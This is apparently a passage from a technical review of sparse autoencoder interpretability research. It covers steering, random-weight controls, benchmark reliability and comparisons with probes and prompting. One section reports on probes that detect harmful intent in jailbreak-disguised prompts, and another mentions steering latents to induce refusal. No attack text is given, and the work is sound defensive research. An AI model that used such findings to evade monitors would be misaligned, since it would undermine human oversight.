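Grant and colleagues found that difference-of-means interventions, SAE reconstructions and distributed alignment search all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the directions in which the activations moved. It matters more to a researcher who wants to explain the network's normal behaviour than to one who only wants to control its output, because the altered activations may produce that output by a route the network doesn't normally take.

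Researchers have no general way yet to tell the harmless cases from the misleading ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so a detector can't be checked against known cases. Grant and colleagues instead add a training penalty that keeps the edited vectors close to natural ones. In a test with distributed alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. For SAE latents, a simpler precaution is to give more weight to effects that already appear within the normal range.

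### When an intervention misses a pattern that matters

Ablating a latent may have no effect because another part of the network does the same job. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant, and their role shows only when both are removed.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found signs of this with three latents in Qwen, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one at a strength of 500 left answers to unrelated requests intact. Suppressing all three sometimes produced a recipe with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of content. This kind of failure occurred in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matching size. Five other sets of three latents never caused it in 360 answers, though they often damaged the text in other ways. Seven cases is a small number,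 and four came from one recipe prompt. The contrast was much larger in Gemma, where amplifying three latents together broke 58.3% of answers to unrelated requests, while amplifying one broke none and random directions of equal size broke 1.7%.

Feature splitting and absorption can hide a pattern in the same way, because ablating one latent leaves the concept's other latents in place. A researcher should therefore ablate all of a concept's latents together before concluding that the network doesn't use the concept.

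Steering at a single strength can also miss latents that work. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a latent with many similar directions around it needs less strength to make a model refuse a request, because steering it activates its neighbours too. An isolated latent needs more, so it would appear to fail when tested at a fixed strength.

### Which latents steer well

Many researchers choose a latent to steer by reading the text that activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows why this often fails. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 activated on the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a latent in layer 22 that promoted words for hair produced fluent sentences about hair.

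To find latents of the second kind, they take the 20 tokens that each latent promotes according to the unembedding matrix, amplify the latent on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,", and look at the token among the 20 that now ranks highest. If this token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, then

output score = [(1 − *r*/*V*) *p*] after steering − [(1 − *r*/*V*) *p*] before

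For a token near the top of the ranking, the output score is roughly the increase in the token's probability. In a random sample of 100 latents per layer, those with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the network, and few latents had both high input and high output scores.

Across all latents, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the promoted tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1 to 1.4. This test is somewhat circular, because the score and the outcome both count the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the text, is more independent. On an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, removing latents with scores below 0.1 raised the AxBench result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to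 threefold, but they are comparing their results with lower figures published earlier. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gains were 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold.

Other selection methods have since outperformed the output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selects latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and this method beat the output score on all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model judge each latent from descriptions of both its inputs and its effects. On 500 latents from Gemma-2-2B, this did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no selection, averaged over different numbers of latents kept. By these figures, the output score did slightly worse than no selection, so its advantage may depend on the model or the test.

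A gradient can also predict the effect of a particular edit. Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and 11 tasks, using one SAE per model. When ablating a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored low partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired earlier, which counted as wrong. The gradient still predicted the effect of steering well at strengths up to a latent's maximum activation, but for most latents it was far off at five times that amount.

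For every model and task, sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. But a large effect isn't necessarily the intended one, so the gradient is best used to shortlist latents to test with real interventions.

A latent's activations sometimes indicate how it affects the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the latents that responded most when researchers edited a stop sign, a red light or a pedestrian into the camera image also tended to increase braking when amplified.

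### Chosen examples and random samples

Templeton and colleagues steered hand-picked latents. How often a typical latent steers as expected is a separate question, and it needs a random sample.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) drew 300 random latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M and steered each one on three prompts. A judge model found the expected change in 57 of the 900 texts, or 6.3%. A label's score on the usual prediction test was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with whether its latent would steer the output. The share of steerable latents could be higher, because they steered every latent at the same strength. Some of the 57 successes may also be chance, since the model's text varied from run to run. Larger models may behave differently.

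Adding a penalty on the SAE's weights raised the success rate to 13.0%, or 72 of 555. That rate excludes the 115 of the 300 sampled latents that had no valid label. If those latents count as failures, the rate falls to 8.0%.

At a success rate of 6.3%, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would still contain about 1,000 that steer as expected, enough to supply many impressive examples. Even when several AI agents searched for good candidates in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), they found latents that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these steered reliably. A study that presents successful examples should therefore also report how many latents the researchers tried and how they chose them.

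## Random controls, known answers and repeated runs

A label score or an editing score is hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary could score by chance. To find out, researchers have made parts of the SAE random or trained ordinary SAEs on random networks. They have also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and repeated the same training from different random starts.

### SAEs with random parts

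Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions that used the same data and settings:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random, which largely determines the text that activates each latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
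- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move a little. If a direction's cosine with its starting point falls below 0.8, the program moves it back to that limit.

They added the soft-frozen version after noticing how little an ordinary SAE's directions moved early in training. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still near their random starting values.

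These are averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the one or five latents most related to a concept. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the benchmark that swaps one attribute of an entity, such as a city.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
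| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each score. The best control scored 0.87 for labels, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 for probing with one latent, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72. No single control achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder had the best probing score but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder had the best editing score but did badly at probing. With five latents, the trained SAE's probing accuracy was at least 0.05 higher than any control's.

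High scores on these tests therefore can't establish that an SAE has learned the network's features. A trained SAE that scores well may still have learned some of them, even though an SAE that learned none can also score well. Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction and describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

Chance raises scores most in the probing test, which picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. In a dictionary that large, some latents will match a concept by luck. The editing results at the other two sites, a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, are uninformative because all the SAEs there, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

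### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn directions that partly match features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. Let *r* be a latent's random starting direction and *f* a feature at right angles to it. The direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* is still within the limit, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6, about 29 times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being close enough to reach a given feature, but this applies to an exact match, and a partial match can still be useful.

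Their results suggest that this small movement matters. The editing score was 0.73 with the limit at 0.8, 0.68 with a stricter limit of 0.95, and 0.56 for a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. Most of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage over an edit that does nothing therefore came from what it learned.

Some of the scores don't depend on the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the right text but added the wrong direction. Chanin also made an SAE with only random weights and set its threshold to match the original's L0.

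| SAE | Probing, five latents | Label score | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder left the probing and label scores unchanged, because those tests depend only on when latents fire. A control with a frozen decoder also does well on them, because its encoder trains normally. When all the weights were random, every score fell clearly below the original's. The controls of Korznikov and colleagues do well partly because training still shapes much of each one.

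The fully random SAE still reached 0.744 on probing, where guessing gives 0.5. From this score alone, a reader might conclude that the SAE was weak but had learned something. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the controls on each score. It would make sense to add a fully random SAE, which needs no training and gives the lowest score worth comparing against.

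### SAEs on random networks

Another control trains the SAE normally but randomises the network under study. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, or used the model's weights from before training.

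They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and scored labels for 100 latents from each. For the largest model, the scores from random networks overlapped with those from the trained network. The scores were further apart for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still carry information about its input. Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are feature directions and *z* lists the strengths of the few active features. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

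*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

A random matrix changes the directions of the features but leaves the same few active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real layers are also nonlinear. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers preserve this sparse structure too and may strengthen it, but they leave open which of these effects matters more in transformers.

The simplest information that survives in an untrained network is the identity of the current token. A latent that fires only on the word "bank" is easy to label, and its label will score well whether or not the network was trained. To check this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

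Heap and colleagues could also tell trained and random networks apart by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the latents there represented more abstract things, but generally stayed low in random networks. A high label score is therefore better evidence that the network has learned something when the latent fires on many different tokens with a shared meaning. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

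### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so researchers use artificial data to count how many features an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then generated vectors by adding up the active features, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the right settings for recovering every feature.

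In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%.

The features they found were almost all among the most common ones, because the loss is an average over all vectors. Missing the most common feature raises the loss about 20,000 times as much as missing the rarest, if both are equally strong when active. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing more than 90% of the features.

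Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200, even though its explained variance was about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it forces every vector to use exactly 20 latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma's activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

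Interference between features is also unusually high in this test. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so when 20 features are active, reading one of them picks up interference of about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44, from the other 19, compared with a feature strength of about 1. Real activations may be easier to separate. Still, TopK's near-perfect result on the equal-frequency data shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other designs failed there.

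### A larger artificial test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at once. By the same calculation, the interference is about 0.2 of a feature's strength. The features also have some of the structure that seems to cause trouble in real networks. About two thirds belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. Some features tend to occur together.

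The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real language model always has more features than an SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matched best. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available to a linear classifier and the SAEs lost some of it.

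Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the true features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data relatively badly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed it best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, which corrects for overlap between directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better and matched the true features worse, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. This supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder over stronger methods.

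Tests on artificial data have so far produced conflicting rankings of SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench and found that TopK matched the true features best and Matryoshka worst. Their ranking may differ from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's partly because the two groups used different settings and measures. Korznikov and colleagues averaged each true feature's cosine with its closest latent, so features that the dictionary has no room for still lower the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the latents that the SAE had, and they didn't test plain TopK. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a design for a real network.

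Both tests assume that features are straight directions, the case SAEs are designed for. A design that fails them probably won't work on a real network, but one that passes could still fail there, for example because some real features are curved.

### How many latents come back

If an SAE found the network's own features, an SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs that saw the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder weights and between their decoder directions.

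Two SAEs trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained on Pythia. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

A latent that doesn't recur can still have a good label. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to have better label scores, but their scores overlapped heavily with those of latents that appeared in fewer. Each run therefore seems to miss some patterns that a person would find meaningful, so a researcher can't conclude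 that a network lacks a concept just because one dictionary has no latent for it.

The share of recurring latents fell with larger dictionaries and higher L0, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Agreement can also be misleading if the runs weren't independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the original Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so similar latents in two of them may partly reflect the shared start.

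### Why some latents don't recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. They compared only decoder directions, so their figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's method would give. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents were either very stable or very unstable.

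The table shows the results for several designs with about 16,000 latents and a similar L0:

| Design | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |

The L1 design is the most stable but has the worst reconstruction, so neither recurrence nor reconstruction is a sufficient measure of quality on its own. More training reduced the share of unstable TopK latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

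Unstable latents mostly represented small details of spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. They also mattered less on average. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, but the unstable latents fired less than half as often.

This can be true even though Delisle and Tan found that the latents with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions usually didn't recur. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents. A few dozen influential but unstable latents would rarely be in those samples, so they would have little effect on the average.

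Unstable latents may also come from structure that recurs across runs. Suppose some features lie close to one plane. One run might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest directions are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents match even though both runs cover the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this on a larger scale. Together, the directions of the unstable latents from one run spanned nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another run. They also built artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Latents for the 80 unrelated features reappeared in almost every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that features sharing a plane can cause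 instability, but not that they cause all of it in GPT-2.

To fix this, they pool the directions from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and keep the 16,384 that recur most often. They then initialize a new SAE with these directions and train it briefly. This SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did comparably well on standard tests, but the method requires several full training runs first. Some of the chosen latents also became less stable during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions can still help reconstruction. Other groups have tried tying directions to actual data points, training on text that the model wrote itself, or giving latents a fixed order.

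Repeated runs are also a useful check on label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many labels still scored well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. For this network, recurrence across runs could distinguish learned from random structure when the label score could not.

### Which benchmark scores hold up

Most new SAE designs are compared on SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs. It includes label scores, the RAVEL editing test and two versions of probing. The original version uses 5 datasets, while the newer one, called sae-probes, uses 113. The other two scores both build on the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions:

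- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on data in which, for example, profession and gender always go together. It then ablates the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced data this closes.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one classifier for each of four professions. It ablates the *N* latents that matter most to one classifier and subtracts the average damage to the other three from the damage to that one.

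Chanin checked these scores in several ways, and SCR and TPP failed. When *N* was 500, both scores fell as training went on, as if the SAE were getting worse. At the standard *N* = 10, SCR still fell for both ordinary BatchTopK SAEs tested.

Chanin also tested the scores on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. A good score should rank SAEs in roughly the same order as their match to the true features. Across 35 trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and this match was 0.65 at *N* = 10 but −0.64 at *N* = 500. Even at *N* = 10, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an artificial one whose latents were exactly the true features. TPP's correlation was about zero at *N* = 10. One possible reason for the failures at high *N* is that a good SAE represents a concept with a few latents, so removing 500 also removes many that belong to other concepts.

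Probing did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the classifier used 16 latents from the dictionary's own range of features. But it did not distinguish well between good SAEs. On single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Label scores and RAVEL require real language, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features.

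### The smallest difference worth believing

Even a valid score varies when someone repeats the test on the same SAE, because the test samples different texts or latents. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and calculated the standard deviation *s* of the results. If two SAEs are each tested once, the difference between their scores should be larger than

2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

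before one can be 95% confident that it isn't noise from the test. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

| Score | Average | *s* | Smallest difference worth believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
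| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For example, on the original probing test with one latent, the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the frozen decoder, a random control, scored 0.692. The difference of 0.029 is below the threshold of 0.035 (3.93 × 0.009), so a single test of each SAE isn't enough to distinguish them. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs and also found no significant difference.

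The same applies to their label scores of 0.87 and 0.90. Chanin's threshold of 0.016 is for tests of 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues tested 200. Sampling a fifth as many latents should make the noise about √5 times as large, which raises the threshold to roughly 0.035. The tests were too noisy to detect a difference of that size, so neither result is enough to show that "our baselines match fully-trained SAEs".

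These thresholds account only for noise in the test, but a comparison between two designs must also account for random variation in training. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four variants: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and the RAVEL editing score. On several others, including SCR at *N* = 10 and the original probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best from each random start. A researcher who trained each variant once and relied on one of those scores would have chosen a design more or less at random.

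## Comparing extracted patterns with simpler methods on practical tasks

A dictionary can pass all the tests described so far and still be less useful than a method that takes minutes to set up. How they compare depends on whether the goal is to detect a property that already has a name, change a model's behaviour, or find something nobody thought to look for.

### Detecting a known property

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each text, they recorded the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary probes took this vector directly as input, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes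 in the training data.

If latents match real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them has fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample. This should help most when the data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples in one class.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
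- **Shifted data:** eight datasets in which the test text differs from the training text, for example because it is in another language.

Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the team simulated a researcher who chooses among five ordinary methods by their validation scores and only then checks the test score. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, the researcher picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score did not improve meaningfully at any setting.

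Validation data are unreliable when the labels are noisy or the test text differs from the training text, so the team compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression under those conditions. Logistic regression did better on average in both. One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail when the text changes. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

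An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But their ordinary probes used only the last token. When they added to the ordinary probes one that learns which tokens to attend to, that figure fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

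Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation for these results, since the test suite built on these datasets was the most reliable score in the audit by *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

### Detecting harmful requests

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

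A linear probe on the residual stream scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE latents couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and also worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the probes on a few latents to generalize better than the linear probe, because a probe with few inputs should be less able to exploit misleading cues.

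Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in an online discussion that such experiments don't really test SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, he argued, because classifiers that use only a few concepts may not generalise better. This is a fair point about sparse probes, but it doesn't easily explain another of the team's results. When they trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on familiar prompts barely changed, but its score on the new prompts fell by about 0.05. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent that mattered for generalising.

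Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental SAE research after this project, also citing negative results from other groups. They kept SAEs as one tool among several and recommended linear probes for monitoring models with little compute.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

Steering might suit SAEs better, since each latent has a direction that can be added to the model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and detection on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma-2 chat models. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE had a candidate latent for each one. The other methods learned from 144 short examples per concept, half of which GPT-4o-mini wrote to express the concept.

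For steering, a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*c*), for following the user's instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that repeats "bridge" endlessly earns nothing for expressing the concept. These are the averages:

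| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

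In the detection test, prompting meant asking a language model to judge the text. In the steering test, it meant putting a written instruction before the user's request, and it performed best by a wide margin. A difference of means also outperformed the SAE latents on both tasks. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a good detection score is no reason to expect good steering.

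Much of the SAE's weakness at detection came from its labels. Using the 144 examples instead of the labels to choose the latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, which suggests that the vocabulary of the machine-written examples was often enough to identify the right answer. This makes the detection test easy for every method that learned from such examples.

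### Steering results since AxBench

The SAE's average steering score at layer 20 of the larger model was about half of prompting's 1.075, even after Arad and colleagues kept only the latents with a strong effect on the output. The SAE's average leaves out every concept whose latent failed this filter, so it isn't useful to someone who needs one of those concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the SAE then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When scored only on expressing the concept, it nearly matched prompting, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the latents do. It still scored below prompting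 overall, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "an exercise in controlled damage". Their method also needs labelled data and covers only concepts that match a latent well.

An SAE method has beaten prompting on at least one narrow task. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about its causes or alternatives to it. The method combines many latents, with weights calculated from how often each one fires on 10,000 to 16,000 example questions of the wanted kind. On Gemma-2-9B, it beat an instruction in the prompt for five of the seven kinds. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because each steering score is the best from 17 strengths and two other settings, while a prompt has no strength to tune.

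Activation methods without an SAE have come closer to prompting in general. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore trained a direction *v* together with a small probe that sets the strength for each token:

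*x* → *x* + *α* ReLU(*w*·*x* + *b*) *v*

Here *α* is the overall strength, and training adjusts *w*, *b* and *v* to imitate successful prompting. They report that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering a model's persona.

That advantage shrinks when side effects are taken into account. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 23 methods on 15 measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere. The version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on all layers reached high concept scores, but with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

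Prompting isn't the best method for every kind of steering task, though. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), it remained the best method on AxBench, where the target is usually a topic, but a newer activation method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. This may be because an instruction to be truthful gives a model less to act on than an instruction to mention baseball.

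### Finding something nobody listed

All these tests use concepts that someone has already named, which gives supervised methods an advantage. Defenders of SAEs reply that extraction without labels is mainly for discovery, because nobody can train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They consider SAEs promising for exploring unexplained failures, and their project includes an example.

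Their harmful and harmless training prompts came from two separate collections. One of the SAE latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes described above, so the linear probe's near-perfect score depends partly on the SAE. Because such faults are in the text, researchers can also use one model's SAE to check data for a model that has none.

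Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faults like this. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and the latent often seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. On sentences with wrong labels, this single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression. This is probably because a probe learns some of the errors in its training labels, while the latent was learned without labels.

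In both cases, however, the team later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same fault. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. An SAE still has a practical advantage because it separates the differences between two sets of text into individual latents, many already labeled, while a probe combines them in one direction. Clustering is another alternative that takes little compute, and it revealed the people holding fish in the image classifier's training photographs.

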